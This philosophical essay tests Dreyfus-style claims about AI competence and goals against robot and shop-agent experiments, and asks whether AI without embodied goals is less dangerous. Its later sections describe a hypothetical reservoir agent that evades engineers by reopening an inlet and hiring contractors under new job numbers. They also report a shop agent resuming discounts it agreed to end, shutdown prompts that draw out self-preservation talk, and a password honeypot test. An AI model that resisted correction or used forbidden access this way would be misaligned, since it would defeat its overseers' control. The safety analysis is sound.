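Google DeepMind also tried the model on more than 200 other tasks in the laboratory. Zhidongxi (智东西), in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), reports that, compared with an earlier model, the success rate rose from 0 to 93 percent for closing the lid of a toolbox, from 29 to 75 percent for taking down a hanging mug and setting it on a table, and from 0 to 52 percent for brushing rubbish into a dustpan. These are large gains in a short time. But the model still fails with the dustpan almost half the time, so its success rate in the factory is a poor guide to how well it does housework.

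### Butter, snacks and a robot dog

Offices and shops are less orderly than production lines. In October 2025 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, published *Butter-Bench*, in which language models directed a robot vacuum cleaner around an office. The overall job was to bring someone butter. The robot's software handled the driving, so the test mainly measured judgement. The model had to work out which of several packages probably contained butter, and to notice if the person waiting had moved away and ask where they were. People completed 95 percent of the tasks on average, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40 percent.

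The customer's disappearance is a small but real change of context, of a kind most robot tests leave out. The robot has reached the right spot, but its job is no longer to hand over the butter there. The models tested are now more than a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

Andon Labs and Anthropic also let a model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by text message. The model had no robot, so people stocked the shop, but its decisions determined which products ended up in the fridge.

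This setting was open because customers could ask for anything. One asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. After others made similar requests, the model began to stock metal cubes and sold them at a loss. Something nobody had planned for thus affected what the model did, as Dreyfus required, but the model didn't respond sensibly. It also charged three dollars for a soft drink that employees could take free from a nearby fridge, and it kept the price after a customer pointed this out. When an employee questioned the model's generous discounts, it agreed to end them but was offering them again within days.

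The shopkeeper agent could explain why discounts were a mistake but kept giving them, a failure Dreyfus would have recognised. Better tools and newer models helped, and in a second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, weeks in which the business lost money became rare. But the agents were still ready to agree in advance on a price for a large amount of onions until someone mentioned that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. That law is the kind of fact Taylor had in mind with his example of the jockey's mother, because nobody would think to list it among the facts relevant to selling office snacks.

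People can also supply the judgement themselves and use a model for the technical work. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), two teams of four employees, none of them robotics experts, tried to get a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. The team with access to Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Because each condition had only one team, luck or talent may explain part of the difference. The experiment shows that a model can help people connect to an unfamiliar machine, but it is weak evidence about whether a model can judge what is relevant, since the people could do that themselves.

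### Whether a robot gives a model the body Dreyfus asked for

In 1972 Dreyfus had no objection in principle to an artificial agent with a body sufficiently like a human one. A defender of his argument can therefore accept every success of a vision-language-action model. Such a model learns from recordings of people controlling robots by hand, often robots with humanlike arms and fingers, and the defender can say that it does well because the recordings give it some of what a body provides.

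Dreyfus could hardly have credited such a machine's success to its body, as this defence does, because he said that a computer on wheels with mechanical arms would not have a body in the sense he meant. Some skills are also easy to move from one body to another. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that Gemini Robotics 2, the version from July 2026, can adapt to a different robot in a few hours, whereas a person's way of moving is tied far more closely to one body.

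The successes of general language models are harder to reconcile with Dreyfus's argument, because these models learned mainly from text and images. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks systems by their results on many robot tests. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 held the first two places, ahead of every network designed for robots.

Language models control robots by writing code, so Playground checked whether skill at coding predicts skill with robots. It usually does, but GPT-6.2 Astra rated 382 points above the trend, which makes its odds of beating a given rival about nine times what the trend predicts. Playground believes that developers have begun to train their models specifically for robots, though public results can't confirm this. If they have, the best "general" models may succeed partly because of the kind of training that a defender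 of Dreyfus would expect them to need.

They are also far from fluent. In one test with real robots, Playground found that the top language model fully completed one in ten of the hardest tasks, at about 30 minutes and $115 per completed task. One reason is the delay between commands, which *Robot-Use Agents* attributes to the models' slow thinking and to internet speeds. Slowness alone isn't enough to defend the competence claim, because a picture that takes half an hour to hang still ends up on the wall. Delay matters more when the frame starts to slip, because a person catches it at once, while the model may still be working out its next command. Playground calculates that if recent progress continues for another year, the leading system will complete about nine in ten of the hardest tasks, in about three minutes each.

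Success in these tests would be strong evidence against Dreyfus's doubts about machines that handle things, but mostly in settings that somebody had prepared. The strongest evidence would come from leaving a robot for months in an ordinary home, where people move the furniture, change their minds and have guests. The body Dreyfus described also had needs, and nobody has given any of these robots needs.

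## Whether successful agents have goals about physical objects

A robot without needs may still straighten a picture every time the picture slips. Whether the robot has a goal about the picture depends on what "goal" means. In the thin sense, a system has a goal about a thing if it reliably puts the thing into some state and restores that state when something disturbs it. In the thick sense, a system has a goal about a thing only if the thing matters to the system, given its own needs and its familiarity with a world. Someone hanging a picture at home usually has a goal in both senses, while an AI agent might have one only in the thin sense.

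### Ten vans

Suppose a bakery asks an agent to have its ten delivery vans washed by Friday evening. The agent has no robot, but it can send messages and look through the cameras in the yard. It books a washing crew and tells the drivers when to leave their vans for washing. On Friday afternoon the crew reports that nine vans are clean and that a pallet of flour is blocking the way to van 3. The camera shows what looks like mud along the side of van 7, one of the nine reported clean.

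An agent that reports "nine of ten washed" and closes the job has only passed on what it was told. An agent with a thin goal about the vans would ask the warehouse to move the pallet, ask the crew to wait, and check that van 3 was washed. It would also ask about van 7 and look again afterwards. If the brown streak turned out to be rust, the agent would leave the van alone.

This conduct could still come from a goal about something else, such as a complete record or a happy customer. One can find out by changing these things separately:

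- **The record.** Someone marks van 7 as clean by mistake. An agent that only wants a complete record has nothing left to do, but an agent with a goal about the van carries on.
- **The customer.** The bakery's manager writes that everything looks great. An agent that only wants approval accepts the thanks, while an agent with a goal about the van mentions the mud.
- **The camera.** The picture freezes on an old image of a clean van. This could fool anyone for a while, but an agent with a goal about the van will ask for a new photograph once it notices that the clock in the picture has stopped.

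If the agent keeps returning to the van through all these changes, it is holding the state of the van steady. It uses the messages and pictures to find out about that state. This is a good reason to say that its goal is about the van and not about the text it produces.

Even a thermostat has a thin goal about the temperature of a room, though it can cope with very few kinds of disturbance.

No amount of such conduct would settle whether the agent has a thick goal. Suppose a yard manager does the same job from home, with the same cameras, and sends the same messages. She has driven these vans, her wages from the bakery pay her rent, and she will be embarrassed if a customer complains about the mud. The vans matter to her because of these facts, which may not show in her messages. Conduct is still evidence, since someone who never checked the vans probably wouldn't care about them. But it is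 good evidence of what matters to a being only if we already know that things can matter to it, and this is disputed in the agent's case.

Asking the agent whether it cares won't help much. In *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, Durt, Froese and Fuchs gave the language model GPT-3 a question from a survey about people's experiences of the Covid pandemic. It replied, much as a human participant might, that it had been feeling more anxious and having intrusive thoughts about the virus. Durt and his colleagues attribute the reply to patterns in how people write about such experiences, and compare the model to an empty glove that moves as if it had a hand inside. An agent that writes "I'm worried about van 7" may be reproducing patterns in people's writing in the same way.

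Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, told twelve models they were about to be shut down. Adding an invented history of reasoning to the prompt increased talk of self-preservation in ten of them. Reminding the models that they had no self or goals reduced it in most. The experiment was small, and a reminder might change a system's output without changing its needs. Still, statements of concern that change with a paragraph of the prompt are poor evidence of a thick goal.

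### The dilemma

According to the goal claim, a system without a bodily background cannot have goals about physical objects. In the thin sense of "goal", an agent that gets van 3 unblocked and van 7 washed again, and does this sort of thing reliably, is a counterexample. In the thick sense, the agent does not refute the claim, because nothing it did shows that the vans matter to it. But then we cannot predict behaviour from the claim alone, since two agents could run the yard equally well even if the vans mattered to only one of them.

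Shakeri chooses the thick sense and accepts the engineering successes. Following Heidegger, Shakeri calls the machine "world-less" and recommends treating it as equipment. Shakeri also argues that a model can be 60 percent confident in one interpretation and 40 percent in another, but can't recognise that some situations call for commitment instead of probability. However, an agent in the yard that is 60 percent sure van 7 is dirty can send the crew back and stand by that decision when they complain. Shakeri could deny that this is real commitment, but then the difference would have no effect on the vans.

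A claim can be true without predicting behaviour. A perfect copy of a painting looks just like the original, even though somebody else painted it. Whether the vans matter to the agent may be a similar fact about its nature or history. If so, defenders of the goal claim can no longer rely on machines' failures as evidence, and they need an argument about what agents are.

### What language models may lack

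Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, give the most detailed argument of this kind. They use three conditions for autonomous agency:

- **Individuality:** the system produces or at least sustains itself, and so marks itself off from its surroundings.
- **Normativity:** what the system needs to keep going sets standards for it, so things can go well or badly for it.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is the source of its dealings with its surroundings and isn't merely pushed around by them.

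A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. It builds its own membrane, and this process makes sugar good for it and poison bad. It changes its movements to get more sugar.

A language model depends on people to keep it running, and it is hard to say whether the system is the trained network, the text passing through it or the hardware. Acting badly does not put it at risk of falling apart, and its standards come from a measure of error that its developers chose. It also acts only in response to input. But Barandiaran and Almendros accept that agents partly meet the condition of interactional asymmetry, because software feeds their own plans and notes back to them.

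Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that a model's behaviour is "purpose-structured", since the model learned from texts full of people's purposes, but that it has no concern for the result. This is a good case against thick goals in current agents, but it doesn't rule out thin ones. They let "goal" apply to both people and machines, and reserve "purpose" for people.

Their account also explains how clean vans can matter to someone whose body doesn't need them. People sustain a web of habits and an identity as well as a body, and someone who sees herself as a good yard manager has standards that come from being one. But this weakens the link between having goals and having a living body, because an artificial system whose own activity kept its habits going might have goals too. Today's agents are far from this, because developers form most of their habits in training and usually leave the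 connection strengths unchanged afterward.

Barandiaran and Almendros also write that models never realise they have made a mistake unless prompted. If this were true of agents, it would count against their having thin goals too. Whether it is true depends on what counts as a prompt. If a camera image of a muddy van does, then the yard manager also needs prompting, since she has to see the mud before she can act. A better question is whether the agent looks at the van without being told to doubt the report. Agents can do this, and people can test how reliably they do it.

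The worry about uncorrected mistakes is reasonable, because they can pile up when nobody is watching. Suppose a job has 50 steps and the agent gets each one right 98 percent of the time, independently of the others. It will finish the job without an error only about 36 percent of the time (0.98<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.36). If it corrects nine in ten of its errors, this rises to about 90 percent. So an agent that never corrects itself will often fail to finish a long job properly, even with a good plan.

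### Whether the agent's words are about vans

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, start from language instead of life. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal, and says "a bat is stuck in the window". Most people would judge that she has said something false, even if her listeners thought she meant the cricket bat. So what she said depends partly on what she intended. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that this holds for words in general, because any string of sounds or letters could mean many things, and something about the speaker has to connect it with one set of conventions.

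Hattiangadi and Schoubye then argue that language models have no suitable intentions. Training teaches a model which tokens tend to follow which, and the same kind of network could process protein sequences with no sign that they differ from text. A model's output would be like a sentence-shaped trail that an ant has accidentally made in the sand. Readers give it what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call "ersatz meaning" by treating it as if a competent speaker had produced it. If this argument is right, the agent's message "please wash van 7 again" doesn't refer to van 7. One might add that a goal the agent has only by producing such sentences isn't about van 7 either.

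Part of their case is that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. This is true only of the numbers that first represent the word, before attention adjusts them to the surrounding words.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also don't require speakers to have their intentions consciously in mind. On their account, an implicit intention is a connection between an inner representation and behaviour, by which what the speaker thinks explains what she says. If an inner state that tracks the mud on van 7 explains why the agent writes to the crew, the agent comes close to meeting this definition. They can reply that nothing makes this state about mud. That reply has some force for a model that has dealt only with text, but less for an agent that compares the crew's report with a picture and keeps sending messages until the van is clean.

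Even if an AI agent's messages meant nothing, the agent could still have some goals. A dog can have a goal about a ball without using words meaningfully, so the argument applies at most to goals that depend on language.

### Inner representations and unstable dispositions

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, defend the opposite view about representation. They take five conditions from the leading theories, because philosophers disagree about what makes an inner state represent something. The state must carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in recognisable reasoning, share the structure of what it represents, and result from a process of selection, such as evolution or training. They argue that language models meet all five conditions.

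In one of their examples, researchers trained a model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. The researchers then trained a separate program to work out, from the model's internal numbers alone, whether each square was black, white or empty. It was wrong only 1.7 percent of the time. So a network can form something like a map of a thing from symbols alone. Othello is a much easier case than a yard, because the moves completely determine the board, whereas messages about a van leave out most facts about it.

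The usual objection is that a model has never encountered a van. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that vans are causally connected to the model, because vans cause people to write about them and this writing shapes the model. They add that many models now process images. This makes it plausible that the agent has inner states about vans, but such states aren't enough for a goal, just as a barometer carries information about storms without having goals about them.

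Goldstein and Levinstein are much less sure about dispositions to act. They consider interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain sufficiently complex behaviour. On this view, a system's desires are whatever its actions tend to bring about, which is close to the thin sense of "goal". Programming agents seem to fit, since they plan, test their work and try again when something fails. But Goldstein and Levinstein see reasons for doubt: a user's prompt sets the agent's goals, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and training may produce only shallow habits.

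Some of these doubts are weaker than they look. The yard manager was also told to get the vans washed, so being given a task doesn't rule out having a goal. Many agents now keep notes between sessions. Even without them, a lack of memory wouldn't rule out goals. Barandiaran and Almendros compare language models to Leonard, a character in the film *Memento* who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. Leonard plainly has goals in the thick sense.

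Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious problem. A small change of wording can lead a model to behave quite differently, which makes it hard to attribute any one goal to it. They suggest that perhaps each session produces a separate agent with its own goals, or perhaps one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind all the different behaviour. If the goal were to please the user, it would be stable, but the vans would matter only as a means to the manager's approval. The manager's premature thanks would help test this, because an agent that wanted only approval would then have no reason to keep working on the vans.

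Thin goals require reliability, so instability matters to whether an agent has them. An agent that checks van 7 when told to "make sure the vans are clean" but not when told to "get the vans washed" has a thin goal about the van under the first instruction and perhaps none under the second. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the evidence is still inconclusive. Whether agents have thin goals probably varies from agent to agent, since some correct themselves much more reliably than others.

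### Breakdowns that nobody foresaw

A defender of the goal claim can still escape the dilemma by saying that the background, meaning familiarity with vans, yards and people, makes correction reliable when something goes wrong that nobody foresaw. An agent can learn how to deal with blocked vans and false reports because they are ordinary troubles that people have often written about. But suppose the windows of van 5 are open because the driver spilled milk and is drying the seats. The paint of the new lettering on van 9 is still soft. Water from the hoses is running towards a step where drivers carry out trays of bread, and the evening is getting cold.

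The agent's instructions mention none of this. Someone used to working in a yard would stop the crew or put down some salt. An agent without a background should tend to fail by achieving the requested state without serving its purpose. It would get the outside of Van 5 clean but leave the inside soaked.

Ackermann and Emanuilov turn a view like this into predictions. For each feature of human existence they take from Heidegger, they predict the errors that a model without it should make and propose a test. For example, a model without a human sense of time should produce anachronisms, such as Aristotle learning from Galileo. A model without a practical grasp of things should misuse objects. In one of their examples, GPT-4 continued a story about a man who had forgotten his umbrella, and had him reach for sunscreen because heavy rain was forecast.

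They accept that systematic tests could prove them wrong, which makes their account more useful than a purely thick reading. But GPT-4 is now an old model, and they attribute much of the later progress to "scaffolding", such as search, tools and prompting methods. They think scaffolding hides the flaw without removing it. If every success counts as scaffolding, no result can refute the theory. The agent's cameras and notes are also part of the system whose goals are in question, just as the yard manager's glasses are part of how she copes. A defender must therefore decide before testing which kinds of help are allowed.

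A fair test would have people and agents manage the yard through the same cameras and messages, so that an agent's lack of hands wouldn't count against it. The organisers would stage new physical breakdowns and clerical ones that people find equally hard, such as a double booking. They would also include harmless oddities, so that an agent couldn't score well by stopping the crew whenever anything looked unusual. The defender should predict that agents fall much further behind people on the physical breakdowns than on the clerical ones. If people resolved 80 percent of each kind, agents might resolve 80 percent of the clerical breakdowns but only 45 percent of the physical ones.

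The prediction would fail if agents did as well as people on new physical breakdowns, over many months and in several workplaces, without anyone writing instructions for each case. The defender would then have to admit either that correction doesn't depend on the background or that a system can acquire the background without a body. A single success or failure wouldn't be enough to settle whether the prediction holds.

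Even a large gap wouldn't establish the goal claim, because the agents' training data may contain too little about soft paint and wet seats. To support the claim, the gap would have to persist when agents got more data and shrink when they got needs of their own. Testing this requires an agent with needs, which nobody has built yet. The robot and shop tests so far can't establish the claim or refute it, since most took place in prepared settings and none compared agents with and without needs.

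### What competence does to each claim

The competence claim, in its general form, says that no formal system can act skilfully in open, everyday situations. Agents that shop, make arrangements with people and recover from ordinary setbacks are clear counterexamples. The narrower claim that such systems will remain unreliable in unforeseen physical breakdowns is still open.

The agent's competence is not evidence for or against the mechanism claim, because that claim is about whether the yard manager's brain applies stored rules.

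An agent that reliably finds and corrects problems with the vans is a counterexample to the goal claim in the thin sense of "goal". Its success is not evidence for or against the claim in the thick sense, because that claim depends on whether anything can go well or badly for the agent itself.

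## Whether a lack of such goals would make AI less dangerous

If nothing can go well or badly for an AI agent, people may seem to have less to fear from it, since a system with no stake in the world would hardly try to take it over. Several writers have moved from a missing body or a missing world to a reassuring conclusion of this kind. Written out in full, the inference is:

1. Current AI systems have no goals about physical things.
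2. Future systems won't have any either.
3. An AI system can cause a catastrophe only if it has such goals.

It follows that AI systems won't cause a catastrophe. This argument is a reconstruction, because the writers who come closest to making it leave out part of it or argue from something other than goals.

### Rao on worldlike experience

In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, an essay about systems such as GPT-3, Venkatesh Rao accepts that AI can do harm in the ways other technology does. A program may misread an X-ray, and a bad software update may cause a pile-up of self-driving cars. Rao thinks engineers can manage these risks as they manage the risk of a bridge collapsing. He rejects only the fear of a superintelligent being whose intentions are hostile or indifferent to ours.

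Rao thinks that fear makes sense only if there is something it is like to be the system, a phrase he takes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's question about what it is like for a bat to be a bat. He doesn't rule this out for machines. He is open to the possibility that if engineers replaced a salamander's neurons one by one with silicon circuits, the result would have experiences.

But Rao thinks a being has such experiences only if it has a "worldlike" experience. A child learns to separate itself from everything else, to distinguish things from its picture of them, and to recognise other minds. It can learn this because it meets an actual world, where it can grasp near things and only look at far ones. A robot might begin to learn this, because it has a location and a boundary, and might care about the matter it is made of. GPT-3 had only text from the internet, which Rao thinks isn't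 about anything in the way an infant's visual field is about the world. At best it could have something like a dream, with a sense of time but none of distance or matter.

Rao says a dreaming system could "possibly" be a special kind of threat, and compares it to a psychotic person attacking someone with a brick. He doesn't expect anything worse, because he thinks such training can't support highly capable action.

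That is a prediction about competence, and it now looks wrong. Models that learned mainly from text and images now finish long programming jobs and control robots. Internet text also seems to be about things. "The car wash is 50 metres away" is about a car wash, and the better models can use the sentence to work out where the car has to be. Rao may still be right that such models have no experiences. But if a model can act capably without experiences, his argument gives no reason to think it needs them to act dangerously.

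### Arguments from intelligence

In the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World: Artificial Intelligence without Fear*, Landgrebe and Smith (2025) argue that an AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. The University at Buffalo's *Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe* gives their two premises: human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system, and nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that lets it run inside a computer.

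At most, this argument rules out a computer that works by simulating a brain. Deep Blue defeated Kasparov without a model of his brain, and language models learn from what people have written, not from a theory of how their brains work. Landgrebe and Smith could reply, as Dreyfus did, that chess is a closed game and everyday life isn't. But people can test how well a machine copes with everyday life, and a machine could do great harm without matching people at everything.

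In Daily Philosophy's *The Myth of Thinking Machines*, Luka Zurkic reports a related argument by Muñoz, Bernacer, Noë and Thompson that language models will never reach human-level intelligence because they have no bodies. Zurkic adds the conclusion that our fear of thinking machines is therefore ungrounded.

These arguments resemble Dreyfus's but don't depend on his. Rao never mentions him, and asks whether a system has experiences, while Dreyfus asked how skilled people cope. Landgrebe and Smith mention him only in passing and argue from mathematics. Muñoz and his colleagues agree with Dreyfus about the importance of the body, but in Zurkic's account of their argument, they don't appeal to him.

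The philosopher Ragnar Fjelland relies on Dreyfus in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence* (2024). He summarizes Dreyfus as holding that computers can't acquire general intelligence because they have no body, childhood or cultural practice. Fjelland considers this basically right and endorses Landgrebe and Smith's arguments, but he rejects their reassuring conclusion. The full title of his paper includes the claim that computers "may still rule the world".

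He expects the danger to come from people losing skills and paying less attention as they come to trust machines, not from a robot revolt. In 1995 the passenger ship *Royal Majesty* was sailing from Bermuda to Boston when its satellite navigation antenna came out of position. The system kept giving a course, which was now wrong, and the crew followed it for thirty hours. The officer on duty failed to see an important buoy but didn't report this because he trusted the equipment. The ship ran onto a sandbar.

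Dreyfus had a similar worry. He ended the 1972 book by warning that the risk was not superintelligent computers but "subintelligent human beings", people who had come to think of themselves as like machines. He played down the danger from superintelligent computers because he thought machines couldn't be like human beings. He didn't argue that lacking goals about physical things would make them harmless.

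The *Royal Majesty* also shows that the inference is too broad. Its navigation system had no goals about ships in any interesting sense, but it still helped to run the ship aground. A much larger accident wouldn't require goals either. The claim that a catastrophe requires goals is plausible only for catastrophes in which an AI system keeps pursuing something while people try to stop it.

### Using "goal" in one sense

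Even with this restriction, the inference works only if "goal" has the same sense, thin or thick, throughout.

Current systems plausibly have no goals in the thick sense, which requires that the goal matter to the system. Jaeger (2023) supports this with much the same biological argument as Barandiaran and Almendros. But there is little reason to think that a catastrophe requires such goals.

Suppose a town gives an AI agent the job of keeping its reservoir full. Engineers find a crack in the dam and start to lower the water, so the agent opens an inlet from another river. When the engineers shut the inlet, the agent reports a fault and sends a contractor to reopen it. They cancel the contractor, and the agent books another under a different job number. The agent does all this even though the water doesn't matter to it. It responds to the engineers as it would to a drought, because both lower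 the water, and having a thin goal just means correcting such disturbances.

If "goal" is meant in the thin sense, it is more plausible that an AI system needs one to cause a catastrophe despite opposition, since people could easily stop a system that gave up at the first obstacle. But current systems do have goals in this sense, at least if some agents already correct problems reliably. The goal also needn't be about anything physical. An agent that only wanted the gauge to read "full" would do much the same to the dam as one that wanted the reservoir to be full, if it couldn't tamper with the gauge.

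| | Thin sense | Thick sense |
|---|---|---|
| Current systems have no goals about physical things | False of any agent that reliably corrects problems | Plausible |
| Future systems won't have any | False for the same reason | Uncertain |
| A catastrophe against opposition requires them | Plausible, with exceptions | Little reason to believe it |

The inference is unsound in both columns. It seems convincing only if "goals" means thick goals in the claim that current systems lack them and thin goals in the claim that a catastrophe requires them. Both claims may be true in those senses, but together they don't show that AI is less dangerous.

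Rao accuses the other side of a similar shift. He complains that people use words like "intention" for thermostats, imaginary machines that turn everything into paperclips, and godlike minds. When he sets his thermostat to 68°F, its intentions match his own, and he sees no further problem. His complaint is fair against anyone who argues directly from thermostats to gods. But the reservoir agent has a goal in the same sense as the thermostat, so one can worry about it without changing what "goal" means. The difference is that the agent can correct more kinds of disturbance, including some caused by people.

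Zurkic writes that a model depends on people's instructions because it has no need of its own to make it act. Andreas Matthias replies in the same Daily Philosophy article that this is also true of soldiers who devastate a country on orders. He expects that if robots become dangerous, it will probably be because they obey a dictator without question. His example shows that someone can do terrible things without having wanted the result. But soldiers have bodies and a lifetime's familiarity with the world, so it doesn't show that a machine without these could fight a war.

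### If a body is needed, people can build one

Near the end of his essay, Rao says he finds training an AI in a robot body much more promising, and grants that it might eventually lead to a real problem of aligning a machine's aims with ours. But he thinks getting that far is about as likely as discovering that ghosts are real.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that if a powerful agent requires a robot body, people will sooner or later give it one. This is an objection to the claim that future systems will lack the relevant goals, but not to the claim about current systems. In a comment that another reader posted under Rao's essay, Byrnes asked whether Rao thought nobody would ever make such an AI, that it wouldn't want to crush humanity, or that it wouldn't be able to. Byrnes disagreed with all three. He argued that "never" is a very long time, that nobody has solved the problem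 of giving an AI the right aims, and that machines will eventually be able to run the same algorithms as the brain of the mathematician John von Neumann, a hundred times faster and in any number of copies. He added that an AI that had learned in a body could still be copied, because the copies could use virtual bodies in a simulation.

This is a good reply to Rao, who gives no argument for his odds, and companies have since connected language models to real robots. But a follower of Dreyfus can say that a robot body wouldn't supply what AI lacks. *What Computers Can't Do* denied that wheels and mechanical arms would be enough, and *Glamour muscles* (2023) defends a similar view. On the paper's account, being embodied means continually helping to determine what one's body does, how it is built and whether it stays whole, so a program that can't move through space might be more embodied than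 a robot that walks and talks.

So Byrnes needs a stronger claim, that people could also build machines with something at stake. Nobody has shown how to do this or that it is impossible. *Glamour muscles* singles out active resistance to annihilation as one feature of living bodies, and a machine with that feature would have a reason of its own to stop people from switching it off.

Current systems pursue only the goals that people assign to them, but Hossaini thinks digital systems may develop the kind of agency that living things have. Hossaini regards this as a nearer threat than superintelligence. The systems wouldn't have to be very intelligent first, since evolution produced robust agency in bacteria, slime moulds and insects long before it produced thought. If Hossaini is right, the absence of thick goals in current systems is reassuring only for now, because later systems may have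 them.

McNulty (2026), in *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world*, reports on a paper in the journal *Neuron* in which neuroscientists recommend giving the next generation of AI a sense of embodiment, partly to make it safer. UCLA Health illustrates the idea with someone passing the salt, who draws on a lifetime of bodily experience and on a sense of who asked and why. On this view, lacking a body makes AI more dangerous. A machine with some equivalent of pain would plausibly be better at recognising what hurts people. But it could recognise this without caring about it, and a machine with a body to protect might put that body first.

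### Judgement against opposition

The sceptics' better argument is that a system without a background may lack the practical judgement to carry out a long plan in the physical world while people are trying to stop it. This argument doesn't depend on whether the system has goals.

Suppose the reservoir agent has to keep the water high for months while the whole town tries to stop it. People change the locks, warn the contractors, and dig a channel round the inlet. Once they notice that the agent never checks whether a contractor is really at the dam, they will send it false reports from someone sitting at home. An agent that does well in tests with ordinary breakdowns may do much worse against opponents who look for whatever it tends to miss.

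Small weaknesses in judgement also compound over a long task. An agent with an independent 90 percent chance of getting past each of 30 unforeseen obstacles will get past all of them only about 4 percent of the time. With a 99 percent chance at each, it will succeed about 74 percent of the time. So these weaknesses can offer real protection, but it can disappear quickly as agents improve.

Repeated attempts would raise the chance of success less than independent attempts would, because copies of the same agent would tend to overlook the same things and the first failure would put the town on its guard. If fifty attempts were independent and each had a 4 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be nearly 90 percent.

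Dreyfus's argument is about competence, so evidence can support or undermine it. Most robot tests so far don't refute it, because they took place in prepared settings where nobody was trying to make the robot fail. But an agent that lacks judgement can get it from people. In Anthropic's robot dog experiment, employees supplied the judgement while the model helped with the technical work, and a criminal group could divide its work in the same way. Some disasters also don't require a long plan. Poor judgement can itself be dangerous, as when an agent fails to see that a cracked dam is a reason to let the water level fall.

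People can also test whether an agent stays within its instructions, without first deciding what its goals are about. Anthropic's shopkeeper agent was offering discounts again within days of agreeing to stop. In a stricter test, the town could forbid the reservoir agent to use the engineers' accounts, leave one of their passwords in a file it can read, and count how often the agent logs in with that password. An agent that does so may be trying to fill the reservoir or get its task marked as complete, or it may just be doing what programmers often do when they find a password. The count doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but the town needs it before giving the agent control of the real valves.
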